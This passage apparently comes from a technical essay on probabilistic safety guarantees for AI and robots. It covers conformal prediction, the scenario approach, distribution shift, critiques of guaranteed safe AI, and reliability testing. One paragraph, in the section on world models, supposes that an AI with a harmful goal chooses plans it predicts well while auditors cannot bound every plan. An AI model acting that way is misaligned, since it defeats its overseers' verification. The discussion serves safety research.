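Steps within one run are rarely exchangeable. A draught that lasts five seconds pushes the robot the same way for fifty steps in a row, so the order of the errors carries information. Whole runs can still be exchangeable if the robot makes them all under similar conditions, and the engineer can give each run a single score.

Suppose the engineer records 999 one-minute runs and scores each by its largest one-step error. If the 990th smallest score is 0.11 m, there is a 99% chance that no error in the next run exceeds 0.11 m. A verifier can use this bound in the argument behind the corridor certificate. If the robot starts near the centre line and no error exceeds the bound, it stays within five times that distance, or 0.55 m, which is short of the wall. The certificate therefore holds for one minute with 99% probability.

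This certificate covers some unmodelled dynamics that made the earlier ones fail, such as the steering delay, which produced errors of up to 0.16 m. If enough of the calibration runs contained errors of that size, the radius would exceed 0.12 m, and the verifier would correctly reject the certificate. However, the method still requires about as much driving as in the table, because a 99% guarantee for an hour takes at least 99 recorded hours.

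*Safe Planning in Dynamic Environments using Conformal Prediction* (Lindemann, Cleaveland and colleagues, 2022) uses whole runs as calibration data to steer a robot around pedestrians. A neural network predicts where each pedestrian will walk, and the calibration runs determine an error radius for each future step. For all the radii to hold at once, the method divides the accepted risk equally among the steps, because the chance of at least one miss is at most the sum of the chances at each step. With a total risk of 5% over 20 steps, each step gets 0.25%, which requires at least 399 calibration runs. The planner then adds the radius to the safety distance around each predicted position. If it finds a route that keeps this wider distance at every step, the robot keeps the original safety distance throughout the run with a probability of at least 95%.

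In a simulation with three pedestrians and 2,000 calibration runs, 498 of 500 test runs (99.6%) stayed within every radius. This exceeds the guaranteed 95% partly because dividing the risk among the steps is conservative. That conservatism caused a problem in a second simulation, in which a car crossed an intersection with four pedestrians. When the planner had to fix the whole 30-second route at the start, the radii were so large that no route satisfied them. The car instead replanned every half second and looked only five seconds ahead.

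The car then broke its safety distance in one of 100 test runs, which is consistent with the 5% limit. But the theorem does not fully cover this controller. Each run had 60 planning steps, and the researchers divided the risk among only 30 because they had too few calibration runs. They also used the smallest radius they had found for each number of steps ahead, and let the planner relax the safety limit when it could not meet that limit.

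The theorem also assumes that the robot's movements do not change how people walk, which is doubtful at close range. *Distributed Interactive Conformal Prediction for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) notes that even updating the safety margins can change a controller's behaviour enough to invalidate the guarantee.

### The scenario approach

Split conformal prediction puts a margin around a fixed model's predictions. The scenario approach, which Marco Campi and Simone Garatti did much to develop, also lets engineers use the recorded cases to choose the design. Suppose an engineer wants to mark out the narrowest strip of floor that the robot needs. Each recorded run is a scenario, and the strip must contain the robot's path in all of them. The violation probability is the chance that the robot leaves the strip on a new run.

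The rank argument gives a first estimate of the chance that a new run leaves the strip. At most two runs determine the strip, the one that went furthest left and the one that went furthest right. A new run leaves it only by going further than all the others on one side. If the runs are exchangeable, the chance of this is at most 2/(N + 1) for N recorded runs, or 0.2% for 999 runs.

Campi and Garatti's theorem goes beyond this average and limits the chance of an unlucky sample. If the design has d adjustable numbers, the probability that its violation probability exceeds ε is at most

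Σ C(N, i) × ε^i × (1 − ε)^(N − i), summed over i from 0 to d − 1,

where C(N, i) is the number of ways to choose i runs out of N. This is the chance of getting fewer than d heads in N tosses of a coin that lands heads with probability ε. Suppose the engineer wants at most 1% of new runs to leave the strip and accepts a one-in-a-million risk that the sample was misleading. A strip centred on the corridor has one adjustable number, its width, and needs 1,375 runs. If the engineer sets the two edges separately, it needs 1,661.

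The theorem doesn't require knowing how the disturbances are distributed. According to *Sequential Randomized Algorithms for Convex Optimization in the Presence of Uncertainty* (2013), it does require that the scenarios be independent draws from one distribution, that at least one design satisfy every scenario in any given sample, and that the problem be convex. Convexity implies that a blend of two acceptable designs is also acceptable, which is true for the strip but generally false for the weights of a neural network. The number of runs needed also grows with the number of adjustable values, so a design with a million of them would need more than 100 million runs at an ε of 1%.

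Engineers can apply the same idea while a system is running. In *Scenario-based Data-Enabled Predictive Control* (2026), each scenario is a sampled sequence of disturbances over the next few steps, and the controller searches for commands that satisfy its constraints under every sampled sequence.

### Probability intervals for a verifier

A verifier that works with probabilities needs the probability that each action will move the system from one condition to another, not just a single radius. *Robust Control for Dynamical Systems With Non-Gaussian Noise via Formal Abstractions* (Badings, Romao and colleagues, 2023) uses the scenario approach to estimate these probabilities from samples.

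Badings and colleagues build an interval Markov decision process. An ordinary Markov decision process lists states, actions, and the probability that each action leads from one state to another. The interval version gives a range for each probability, such as 2% to 5%. To build one, they divide the possible positions and speeds into regions. For each action, they check where each sampled disturbance would take the system, count how many samples end in each region, and turn the counts into intervals. They then compute the policy with the highest worst-case probability of reaching the goal while avoiding unsafe regions. If that probability is too low, they collect more samples to narrow the intervals and try again.

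This is the kind of model Dalrymple and colleagues define, because each state and action leads to a set of distributions. In the tank example, an expert supplied the 1% to 4% range for the pump's failure rate. Here the range comes from data, with a stated confidence that all the intervals in the model are correct. That confidence does not fall as the run gets longer, because an interval that contains the true probability does so at every step. In the paper's tests, the verification software handled models with hundreds of millions of transitions.

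The worst-case probability of harm can still build up over many steps, and it does so quickly when there are few samples. Suppose that none of 1,000 sampled pushes would move the robot from a region near the wall into the wall. At 99.9999% confidence, a standard calculation puts the upper limit on the true probability of a hit at about 1.4% per step. If the robot spends 100 steps in that region, the worst-case chance of hitting the wall is about 75%. It would take about 1.4 million samples without a hit to lower the limit to 1 in 100,000 per step, and the worst case over 100 steps to about 0.1%.

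Badings and colleagues assume that the system's equation is linear and that the engineer knows all of it except the noise. The noise can have any distribution, but that distribution must stay the same over time. The samples can come from experiments, historical data or a detailed simulator. If they come from a simulator, the confidence applies to the simulated wind, and the engineer still has to show that the real wind is similar.

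### When the next case is different

Conformal prediction and the scenario approach both assume that future cases resemble the recorded ones. *Conformal Prediction Beyond Exchangeability* (Barber, Candès and colleagues, 2022) calculates how much coverage conformal prediction can lose when future cases differ. The paper measures the difference by total variation distance, the largest gap between the probabilities that two distributions give to the same event. This distance is zero for identical distributions and one for distributions that never overlap.

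Take the sequence of n calibration errors followed by the new error, and swap the new one with calibration error number i. Let d_i be the total variation distance between the distributions of the original and the swapped sequence. Then

coverage ≥ 1 − α − (d_1 + d_2 + … + d_n)/(n + 1).

If the cases are exchangeable, every d_i is zero and the usual guarantee holds. If they are only independent, each d_i is at most twice the distance between the distributions of case i and the new case. If the robot moves to a corridor where this distance is 0.005 for every recorded step, coverage could fall from 99% to 98%, doubling the miss rate.

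The loss adds to the miss rate, so it weakens guarantees against rare events the most. With a target of one miss in a million, a distance of only 0.001 allows a miss rate of about 0.2%, roughly 2,000 times the target. Even with a million calibration errors, an engineer could have a nearly useless bound because conditions had changed slightly.

The formula gives a usable number only if someone can put an upper limit on the distances. Barber and colleagues write that the result is "meaningless" if the distances are very large, and that users need some prior knowledge of how the data might change. If the new case comes from a distribution unlike anything in the log, no method can guarantee coverage without further assumptions.

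For gradual change, they suggest giving recent errors more weight. If each error counts 0.99 times as much as the one after it, a sudden change 500 steps ago lowers coverage by at most 0.7 percentage points. But however long the log is, its total weight is then less than that of 100 full-weight errors, which is too little for a finite radius at a 1% miss rate. A miss rate of one in a million would require a memory of about a million steps, so the bound would adapt very slowly after a change.

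They tested this on records of electricity use and prices in two Australian states between 1996 and 1999. The target was to cover 90% of outcomes. Ordinary conformal prediction covered 85.2%, because the quantity it was predicting became noisier in the middle of the period. The weighted version covered 89.0%. When they shuffled the same data into a random order, which makes it exchangeable, the ordinary method covered 89.9%. Another remedy, adaptive conformal inference, adjusts the intervals as outcomes arrive.

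### Correcting for a known shift

Engineers can restore the full guarantee for one kind of change, covariate shift, in which the mix of situations changes but the outcomes within each situation keep the same distribution. *Conformal Prediction Under Covariate Shift* (Tibshirani, Barber and colleagues, 2019) weights each calibration error by the density ratio, which is how common its situation is in the new setting divided by how common it was in the old one. If the side door is open on 1% of steps in the old corridor and 10% in the new one, each error recorded with the door open counts ten times as much as before, and every other error counts about 0.91 times as much.

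The researchers tested the method on 1,503 measurements of noise from aerofoils, resampling the test cases to create a shift. With a target of 90%, ordinary conformal prediction covered 82.2% of the shifted cases on average. The new method covered 90.8% when it used the true density ratio, and 91.0% when the researchers estimated the ratio by training a classifier to tell old situations from new ones. The test was favourable because the data had only five input variables and the researchers had created the shift with a simple formula.

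An engineer about to deploy a robot usually does not know the ratio. Estimating it takes a large sample of situations from the new setting, but not their outcomes. If the door never opened in the old corridor, the ratio is infinite and no weighting can help. Large finite ratios are also a problem. *Sharp training-conditional coverage for conformal prediction under covariate shift* (2026) gives an example with a largest ratio of 21, where any bound that scales with this ratio in effect makes the calibration set 21 times smaller. The robot's 999 errors would then count as about 48, too few for a finite radius at 1%. In *Benchmarking uncertainty quantification for engineering regression under graded distribution shift* (2026), the weighted method abstained on up to 76% of cases, even though it can handle that kind of shift in principle.

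The correction also fails if the same situation starts to produce different outcomes, for example because the robot's wheels have worn. According to the benchmark, the most dangerous shift is one that does not show up in the recorded inputs. In the benchmark's air-quality data, coverage fell in the first weeks of deployment and stayed low.

Coverage can fall far below its target. *Calibration, Uncertainty Communication, and Deployment Readiness in CKD Risk Prediction* (2026) tested five models that detect chronic kidney disease, each with a coverage target of 90%. On test patients from the original data set, coverage ranged from 80.3% to 98.4%. On patients from a different source, the MIMIC-IV demonstration set of hospital records, it ranged from 20.6% to 24.7%. The study attributes the drop to differences between the two groups of patients, since conformal prediction offers no guarantee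 when the groups are not exchangeable.

It can be hard to tell which differences between calibration and deployment will matter. *A Unified Perspective on Conformal Prediction and Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2026) tested a simple model on recorded city traffic, assuming that every vehicle keeps its present speed and heading. Calibrating in Boston and testing in Singapore made almost no difference, with 90th-percentile errors of 23.9 m and 23.7 m. But a split conformal margin with a 90% target covered only 66.9% of cases when vehicles were turning. The model's errors depend on how vehicles move, and an engineer who compared only the two cities would not have discovered the problem with turns.

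## The case that no trustworthy bound exists in an open world

Sceptics of guaranteed safe AI doubt that anyone can know how wrong a model might be in an open world, where events can occur that no one listed in advance. An engineer who learns that a traffic model fails when vehicles turn can widen the margin for turning vehicles, but the sceptics worry more about conditions that nobody has noticed.

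### Missing rules and missing measurements

Formal verification works on systems with a complete set of rules, such as a programming language. Andrew Dickson argues that physics, chemistry and biology have no such set, in one of the two main critiques that Ammann's *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* answers. For example, the engineers of the Perseverance rover, which landed on Mars in 2021, had a guarantee that bugs would not make its onboard software fail. The guarantee did not cover the landing, or even a defective transistor in the rover's computer.

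Dickson adds that even a complete set of rules would need detailed data about the starting conditions, and that nobody could collect such data for a human body or a city. How much this matters depends on whether errors grow. The corridor robot removes a fifth of its offset at each step, so an error of 0.5 m in its starting position shrinks to less than 1 cm after 18 steps. If a system doubles every error at each step, an error of 1 mm grows to about 1 m in ten steps, so measuring the start a thousand times more precisely extends the forecast by only ten steps.

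Ammann replies that incomplete data are enough if the guarantee only has to state a limit. This is right for the robot. But in the doubling system, the range of possible states also doubles at each step and soon includes unsafe ones. The reply therefore depends on Ammann's restriction of the approach to fields without much chaos.

Dickson would accept rough estimates of failure rates, but thinks advocates want proofs of zero failures. Ammann calls this a false choice, because a verifier can also prove that the chance of overheating is at most 1%. Ammann's reply corrects Dickson's description of the goal, but the 1% bound still depends on the model.

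A proof must also describe the right machine. Dickson asks how anyone could know that a device matches the one in the proof and has no manufacturing defects or hidden back doors. In 2025, Ammann proposed addressing this by authenticating certificates cryptographically and using tamper-resistant hardware. In the May 2026 programme thesis, Ammann still lists this among the open challenges.

### Moving the problem

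In the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, Zac Hatfield-Dodds, who maintains the software-testing tool Hypothesis, distinguishes the properties that people want, the specification, the program that implements it, and reality. There is a gap between each of these and the next, and a proof about the program doesn't close the gap between the program and reality. On this view, the architecture of Dalrymple and colleagues has not solved the safety problem: "you've just moved it around a bit". Developers now have to convince others that the world model matches the world. Hatfield-Dodds would rather they spent the time on threat modelling, which means asking directly what could go wrong and why it would or would not happen.

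Dalrymple and colleagues answer that every safety strategy relies on beliefs about the real world, and that a world model makes them explicit. This is a fair reply to anyone who offers testing or threat modelling as a way to avoid assumptions, since a list of threats can also omit the one that matters. But Hatfield-Dodds does not claim that threat modelling gives a guarantee, and supports formal verification as one part of a wider portfolio. The dispute is mainly about whether a formal model adds enough confidence to justify the effort of building it.

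Making a model cautious does not avoid the effort of making it predict well. In an online discussion of the paper by Dalrymple and colleagues, one reader gave the example of checking software for flaws that its defenders do not yet know about. If the world model cannot distinguish flawed code from safe code, a cautious verifier has to block all the code. Being conservative about the remaining uncertainty helps only after the model can predict well.

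Hatfield-Dodds also argued, in a reply to *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI*, that runtime monitoring would be "entirely pointless" if there really were a guarantee. This objection works against an unconditional guarantee. If the guarantee holds only while the model is right, a monitor is clearly useful, but developers who plan to install one concede that the model may be wrong.

### Pedestrians, kangaroos and meteors

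Self-driving cars are a good test because they do a narrow task in an open environment. In *Proveably Safe Self Driving Cars [Modulo Assumptions]*, Manheim proposes combining verified low-level software, sensors with known failure rates, and a set of driving rules called Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS). These rules formally define what a car must do to avoid causing an accident. A simple verified program could enforce them on an unverified AI driver.

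Tom Dietterich, a machine-learning researcher at Oregon State University, replied in a comment that this approach handles known hazards well but that perception is harder. He regards uncertainty from ordinary randomness, in cases like those in the training data, as a solved problem. Epistemic uncertainty comes from what the system has not learned, including kinds of object it has never encountered. The system can detect a new kind of object only if its internal representation distinguishes that object from familiar ones. If the vision system gives a person on a new type of scooter nearly the same representation as a person on foot, no later calculation can recover the difference.

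Dietterich thinks nobody can guarantee such a representation. The car also has to predict how toddlers, deer and kangaroos will move. Dietterich concludes that "safety in an open world cannot be proved" because a proof would need perfect quantification of epistemic uncertainty. *Key Concepts in AI Safety*, from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, similarly argues that engineers who trained a car in San Francisco can prepare for Boston's weather if they know the car is going there, but usually cannot know which surprises to prepare for.

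A bound does not have to be "perfect" for a proof to hold, since an upper limit that is much too high is still valid. The difficulty is finding a limit low enough for the car to be useful. Suppose a car at 18 km/h takes one second to stop, and the only safe assumption about an unfamiliar object is that it moves at no more than 20 metres per second. The car then needs about 20 metres of clear space on every side, whether the object is a kangaroo or something nobody has seen before. Few city streets have that much room. If the assumed maximum speed were lower, the car could drive, but someone would have to justify the lower figure for objects that nobody has listed.

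Manheim accepted Dietterich's conclusion as a general claim but denied that it affects the narrower aim of building cars that do not cause accidents. Dietterich had proposed that researchers state their assumptions explicitly and measure progress by how far they can reduce them. At Dietterich's suggestion, Manheim added "Modulo Assumptions" to the title.

The post also shows how hard it is to state them all. Its original text said that if other cars obeyed the law, cars following RSS would have accidents only when their sensors were wrong. Later edits added the conditions that no pedestrian jumps into the road outside a crossing, nobody does anything else illegal that the car cannot dodge, and no meteor or lightning strikes. One reader pointed to slippery roads, misread road layouts and obstructions that force cars off the marked road. Manheim answered that the RSS paper deals with most of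 these objections and that ordinary safety analysis covers braking. The reader replied that the paper assumes pedestrians follow the rules too.

This exchange somewhat supports the claim that explicit assumptions are easier to criticise, since readers of a blog post quickly found gaps in the first list. But nobody had a way to tell when the list was complete.

Dietterich's alternative treats safety as something people have to maintain. In *Can We Make Machine Learning Safe for Safety-Critical Systems?* (2025), a set of lecture slides, Dietterich recommends watching for anomalies and near misses and redesigning the system continually, because "Design is never finished". The comment to Manheim warns that the biggest threat is often budget cuts and staff turnover in the organisation responsible for this work, a threat that a model of the car and the road would leave out.

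### The chance that the argument is flawed

A certificate gives the risk on the condition that its model is right. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, show how to include the possibility that it is not. They were examining assurances that particle colliders would not destroy the Earth. If X means that the catastrophe occurs and A means that the safety argument is sound, then

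P(X) = P(X | A) × P(A) + P(X | not A) × P(not A)

The safety report supplies only P(X | A), the risk if its argument is sound. Suppose a certificate puts the risk of harm from an AI system at one in a billion. Suppose also that the world model has a one in a thousand chance of being wrong, and that harm follows in 1% of cases if it is. The total is

0.000000001 × 0.999 + 0.01 × 0.001 ≈ 0.00001

or about one in 100,000. This is ten thousand times the certified figure, and 99.99% of it comes from the second term, which is outside the certificate. The first row of the table gives this case, and the third gives an example from Ord and colleagues.

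| Certified risk | Chance that the model is wrong | Chance of harm if it is wrong | Total risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in a billion | 1 in 1,000 | 1% | about 1 in 100,000 |
| 1 in a trillion | 1 in 1,000 | 1% | about 1 in 100,000 |
| 1 in a billion | 1 in 1,000 | 0.1% | about 1 in a million |
| 1 in a billion | 1 in 10 million | 1% | about 1 in 500 million |

*Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) reports that a physicist discussing the safety of the Large Hadron Collider spoke of probabilities below 10⁻⁴⁰. The paper concludes that most of the upper bound on the risk must come from the chance that the safety assessment is flawed. Reducing the certified risk a thousandfold therefore barely changes the total risk.

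The one-in-a-thousand figure is a guess, but Ord and colleagues give reasons to think it is not too high. They cite an estimate that journals would retract between 0.1% and 1% of biomedical papers if all of them received as much scrutiny as those in the top journals. An earlier collider's safety analysis put one risk below two in a billion per year, using an argument of about 30 steps. If each step had a one in 10,000 chance of an error, the whole argument would have a 0.3% chance of being flawed.

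That collider had already run for five years when Nick Bostrom and Max Tegmark, later a co-author of "Provably safe systems", found a flaw in its safety case. The argument had treated the Earth's survival as evidence that such collisions are safe, but observers can only find themselves on a planet that has survived. Their corrected estimate of the risk was still tiny. A modelling error in the 1954 Castle Bravo nuclear test had worse consequences. The designers predicted a yield of 4 to 8 megatons, but their model left out a contribution from lithium-7. The actual yield was 15 megatons, and the fallout killed a fisherman.

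A computer-checked proof helps with part of the problem. Ord and colleagues divide an argument into its theory, its model and its calculations, and consider an error rate of one in a thousand reasonable even for a simple calculation. A verifier can remove almost all calculation errors, but it would not find the missing lithium reaction or the delay that the corridor robot's equation omits.

Errors in a shared model also cause harm in clusters. If a thousand robots operate under the same certificate, its model is wrong, and each robot then has a 1% chance of causing harm, there would be about ten accidents. A thousand independent risks of one in 100,000 would almost never cause more than one accident.

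A second, independent argument reduces the chance that every argument is wrong, so Ord and colleagues do not consider the problem hopeless. The Large Hadron Collider's safety case gave several reasons why black holes would be harmless, including that they should evaporate and that, if they did not, dangerous ones would have destroyed stars that astronomers can still see. If two world models each had an independent one in a thousand chance of being wrong, both would be wrong one time in a million. If the chance of harm in that case were the same 1%, a system certified under both models would have a total risk of about one in 100 million. However, two teams who learned from the same textbooks could easily leave out the same effect.

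### Putting the doubt into the model

Dalrymple and colleagues advise including this doubt in the world model. A modeller could do so by adding a state called "something else", which the system enters with a probability of one in a thousand. If the model sets no limit on the chance of harm in that state, the verifier must treat harm there as certain, and the certified risk rises from one in a billion to about one in a thousand. If an expert limits that chance to 1%, the certified risk is one in 100,000, the same as in the formula. The certificate now accounts for the doubt, but both new numbers come from the expert's judgement.

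Ord and colleagues explain why no model can fully allow for its own failure. An argument can allow for errors in one of its parts, but allowing for the failure of the whole argument requires a higher-level argument, which might also be flawed. They also warn that using the most extreme values the known data allow is not enough. In the nineteenth century, Lord Kelvin used the Earth's temperature and the conduction of heat to estimate its age at 20 to 40 million years. His calculation left out the heat from radioactivity, which nobody had discovered yet. A wider temperature range would not have revealed the missing heat source.

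Manheim hopes that infra-Bayesian methods will help with hypotheses outside the model. These methods can cover surprises in whatever the modeller leaves unspecified, but the modeller still has to choose what to leave unspecified.

Another reply is that the guarantees are meant for well-understood domains. Ammann aims them at AI systems that could help people cause large-scale harm but could not discover and exploit new physics by computation alone. Each application would be narrow, but a shared method of building them would let the approach cover many domains. The reply is strong where engineers also control the surroundings, as they do for a program on a known processor. It is weaker for a delivery robot, which has only one job but works on pavements where engineers can't predict everything it will encounter.

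### What a dangerous AI would have to know

Dalrymple and colleagues argue that an AI able to carry out complicated plans reliably would show that accurate models are possible, which conflicts with the sceptics' premise that such models are out of reach.

Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, provide the best formal support for this inference. They prove that an agent which performs well enough on a wide range of multi-step goals must contain a predictive model of its environment, and that an outsider can extract the model from the agent's choices. For example, a maintenance robot may either repair a machine or fetch an engineer. If a competent robot chooses the repair, this is evidence that the repair is more likely to succeed. By offering many such choices, the outsider can estimate the probability of each result of each action. If the true probability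 is P, the error is at most

√( 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) )

where n is the number of successive sub-goals that the agent can handle, and δ limits how far its success rate falls short of the best possible agent's.

If an agent has no shortfall on goals of up to 101 sub-goals, the model extracted from it gives the probability of a 50% event to within about 7 percentage points. For a one-in-a-million event, the error can be about 140 in a million, so the model's estimate might be zero or about 140 times the true value. To guarantee an error no larger than the probability itself, the agent would need to handle about two million successive sub-goals, or two billion for a one-in-a-billion event. Richens and colleagues note that agents need not learn such rare events, but a certified risk of one in a billion depends on them.

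Reliable planning requires a much less accurate model than bounding the probability of a rare accident does. An AI that predicts each step of a ten-step plan correctly 99% of the time can complete the plan about 90% of the time, which would make it very dangerous. Its estimate of a rare accident's probability could still be wrong by a large factor.

The theorem also assumes that the environment is finite, fully visible to the agent and governed by fixed probabilities, and that the agent can reach any state from any other. The last condition excludes irreversible events such as a death. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026) extends the result to environments that the agent can only partly see, and to less general agents.

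An AI can have an accurate world model without auditors having one. Richens and colleagues suggest that auditors could extract the model without access to the AI's internal workings. They tested their method on a random environment with 20 states and five actions. The average error was low even though the agents failed completely at some goals, but a low average can hide large errors about rare events. To use the method in a hospital, auditors would first need to list all the relevant states, which is much of the work of building a world model. They would also need to know δ, which depends on how well the best possible agent could do in that hospital.

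The theorem does limit what an AI can do. If no one can learn a domain's dynamics well enough, no agent is guaranteed to succeed at long plans there, and any agent will have to learn as it goes. But an AI with a harmful goal can choose a plan that uses only the parts of the world it predicts well, while an auditor has to bound the outcome of every plan the AI might choose.

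## Whether data can confirm a bound

Researchers who take their bounds from recorded data treat the record as evidence, while sceptics reply that it may not include the dangerous conditions. Who is right depends partly on the kind of bound. Data can refute a worst-case bound but can't prove it. In the corridor, a single push of 0.11 m refutes the engineer's limit of 0.1 m, but even after a million smaller pushes, the next one could exceed the limit. Data can support a probabilistic bound with a stated confidence, but rarer failures require more data.

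Even refuting a bound takes some work, because the engineer cannot measure a push directly. The log contains only positions, so when the robot ends up somewhere the equation did not predict, the cause may be a push or an error in the equation.

### Model invalidation

Smith and Doyle (1992), in *Model Validation*, devised a test for this situation in robust control, the branch of control theory that designs controllers to work for every system within stated bounds. The engineer supplies a model, a limit on the unknown inputs, a limit on the model's error and the record of an experiment. The test looks for a combination of input and error, both within their limits, that would have produced exactly the recorded measurements. If no such combination exists, the bounds are false. Strictly speaking, Smith and Doyle write, "it is never possible to validate a model, only to invalidate it". Even if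 the test finds a combination, a later experiment may still refute the bounds.

The test assumes nothing about the real system, unlike the guarantees from system identification, so a refutation is conclusive. A pass is much weaker evidence. Smith and Dullerud, in *Nonlinear Functional Characterizations of Uncertainty in Model Validation*, say that the data then "corroborate" the model, and point out that the combination the test finds need not match what really happened. The test gives a lower limit on the mismatch between model and system, but a certificate needs an upper limit.

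Poolla, Khargonekar and colleagues (1994), in *A time-domain approach to model validation*, work directly with the sequence of measurements. Let z be the signal that enters the unknown part of the system and v the signal that comes out. Suppose the unknown part is linear, may change over time, and never amplifies a signal by more than a factor γ. As Smith and Dullerud summarise the result, such a part could have turned z into v exactly when, at every step k,

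v(0)² + … + v(k)² ≤ γ² × [z(0)² + … + z(k)²]

The inequality has to hold at every step, and not only for the final totals, because an effect cannot come before its cause.

Suppose the corridor robot stays exactly 0.2 m from the centre line at every step. The equation predicts 0.16 m each time, which is 0.04 m too low. The offset z is 0.2 m, and v is whatever part of the 0.04 m difference comes from an error in the equation.

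| Limit on pushes | Limit γ on the model's error | Could the bounds have produced this log? |
|---|---|---|
| 0.10 m | 0 | Yes |
| 0.03 m | 0 | No, so the data refute them |
| 0.03 m | 0.05 | Yes |
| 0 | 0.2 | Yes |

### Pushes or model error

In the first row of the table, the equation is right and a steady draught pushes the robot by 0.04 m at every step. If no draught is ever stronger, the robot will always stay within 0.2 m of the centre line. In the last row, the air is still and the steering has stopped correcting. A push of only 0.01 m per step would then carry the robot from 0.2 m off the centre line to the wall in 40 steps.

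Smith and Doyle point out that an engineer can usually attribute all of the prediction error to noise or all of it to the model, and they call choosing the bounds "a poorly posed problem". The choice matters for control because a linear model whose only uncertainty is added noise cannot represent a loss of stability that its equations do not predict. For example, if the engineer attributes all the error to draughts, no proof based on that model will show that the steering might fail.

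Another experiment can distinguish between the two explanations. If the engineer places the robot 0.4 m from the centre line, the draught would leave it at 0.36 m after one step, and the failed steering would leave it at 0.4 m. Oomen and Bosgra (2008), in *Estimating disturbances and model uncertainty in model validation for robust control*, develop this idea. A disturbance by definition does not depend on the input, so they apply the same input many times. The disturbances average out, but an error in the model recurs every time.

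In a simulation of the method, the model's true error was 0.1. With ten repetitions, noise could explain the whole discrepancy between the model and the data, so the smallest model error consistent with the data was zero. As the number of repetitions rose towards 10,000, this estimate approached 0.1. An engineer who stopped after ten would have had a model that passed the test and an error bound that was too small. The result also applies only to the kind of input used in the experiment, so checking the whole model requires a set of experiments that spans all possible inputs.

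Waszak and Andrisani (1999) observe in *Uncertainty Modeling via Frequency Domain Model Validation* that most of the literature on robust control assumes, without checking, that the uncertainty bound covers the real variations. According to *Validating Uncertain Aircraft Simulation Models*, the rigorous tests linked to robust control apply only to simple models, while statistical tests apply widely but generally give no definite guarantee. A world model of a street would be far more complicated than the models the rigorous tests can handle.

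### Three divided by n

A probabilistic bound limits the probability p that a trial fails. If p is the same for every trial and the trials are independent, the chance of n trials without a failure is (1 − p)^n. This falls to 5% when p is about 3/n, so after n trials without a failure, the 95% upper limit on p is about 3/n. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, recommended this rule to surgeons who report no cases of a complication. After 100 operations without a certain injury, the injury rate could still be as high as 3%.

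To support a limit of one failure per billion hours, an engineer needs three billion hours of testing without a failure, which is about 340,000 years for a single machine. One failure raises the requirement to about 4.7 billion hours.

In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, Butler and Finelli calculate how long it would take to observe a failure in aircraft and similar systems. Their example is a system with a one in a billion chance of failing during a ten-hour mission, or an average of one failure every ten billion hours. With 10,000 copies running at once, the first failure would take an average of 114 years. They add that tests of such expensive systems rarely involve more than ten copies.

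Fatal road accidents are much more common than that, but Kalra and Paddock (2016) still got discouraging numbers in *Driving to Safety*, a report from the research organisation RAND. Their benchmark was the 2013 rate for human drivers in the United States, 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. They assumed a fleet of 100 self-driving cars driving day and night at an average of 25 miles an hour.

| What the test should establish, with 95% confidence | Miles | Time for 100 cars |
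|---|---|---|
| The death rate is no higher than the benchmark, if nobody dies during the test | 275 million | 12.5 years |
| The death rate to within 20%, if it equals the benchmark | 8.8 billion | 400 years |
| The death rate is below the benchmark, if it is really 20% lower (with an 80% chance of detecting this) | 11 billion | 500 years |

If the cars were only 5% safer than people, the last figure would be 215 billion miles. Injuries are frequent enough to test. Driving 3.9 million miles without one would support the first kind of claim, and the fleet could drive that far in two months.

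Robotaxi companies now run fleets of thousands of cars, so these waiting times are out of date. At the same speed and hours, 3,000 cars would cover 275 million miles in about five months. But much of that driving happens after the public is exposed to the risk, and Kalra and Paddock asked whether testing could establish safety before then. They concluded that testing could not do this for deaths and injuries, and recommended pilot studies and rules that change as evidence comes in.

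Butler and Finelli identify a favourable case, in which a system acts rarely and can be tested quickly. If a program receives one input a month and each test takes a tenth of a second, the expected test time for their target falls to 16 days. An AI system that drew up a monthly order for a hospital pharmacy might qualify. But testing it would take far more months of realistic data than any hospital has, so the data would have to come from a simulator. A failure rate measured this way holds for the simulated hospital, not necessarily a real one. Wang, Zhang and colleagues note in *Towards Safe World Models* that a physics simulator may state the conditions in which it is valid, whereas a learned simulator depends on its training data and on how well it generalises.

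### Trends and backups

Developers sometimes hope to establish such low rates by extrapolation. Butler and Finelli examined programs whose failure rates other researchers had recorded after each bug fix. In one program, the chance of failure per input fell from 98% after the first fix to less than 0.1% after the sixth, roughly along a straight line on a logarithmic scale. At ten inputs a second, the ten-hour target requires a failure probability below 2.8 × 10⁻¹⁵ per input. If the trend continued, the program would reach that level after 23 fixes, but the 23rd bug would take about 340,000 years to appear. The calculation also assumes that the trend holds at rates nobody has observed.

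The bound that redundancy can support depends on whether failures are independent. Suppose three teams write separate versions of a program, and a voter overrules any version that disagrees with the other two. If each version fails once in a million runs and runs once a second, and the failures are independent, the system fails with a probability of about one in 100 million per hour. Butler and Finelli calculate that without independence, that probability could be anything from zero to about one in 100.

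Experiments cannot establish independence at such low rates. If joint failures occurred once in ten million hours, a century of testing would probably not produce one, even though that rate might be a thousand times what independence implies. Knight and Leveson tested independence at higher failure rates, where experiments are possible, by running 27 versions of one program on a million inputs. Butler and Finelli report that far more failures coincided than independence predicts. Separate teams do make the same mistakes, which supports the earlier worry about certifying a system under two separately built world models.

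Butler and Finelli reach a conclusion similar to Smith and Doyle's. Experiments can show that a model of how failures coincide is wrong, but "never that a model is accurate for ultrareliable software". They add that the choice between redundancy and formal verification at this level of reliability has to be based on extrapolation or on reasoning without experiments.

### What prior evidence adds

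Before engineers test a system, they usually know something about how the team worked and how similar systems have performed, and a computer may have checked a proof of the code. Bayesian inference can combine such knowledge with the test record. Without that knowledge, a record with no failures supports little. Littlewood and Strigini showed in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems* (1993) that if an assessor starts by treating all failure rates as equally plausible, then after t hours without a failure the chance of another t hours without one is only 50%. Littlewood concludes in *The Problems of Assessing Software Reliability* that the reliability anyone can claim with scientific justification is "relatively modest".

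The 50% depends on the prior chosen to represent ignorance. Another standard prior, which gives more weight to low failure rates, raises it to 71%. Winkler, Smith and Fryback (2002), in *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems*, argue that real prior information is especially valuable when no failure has occurred, partly because supposedly neutral priors lead to conflicting conclusions.

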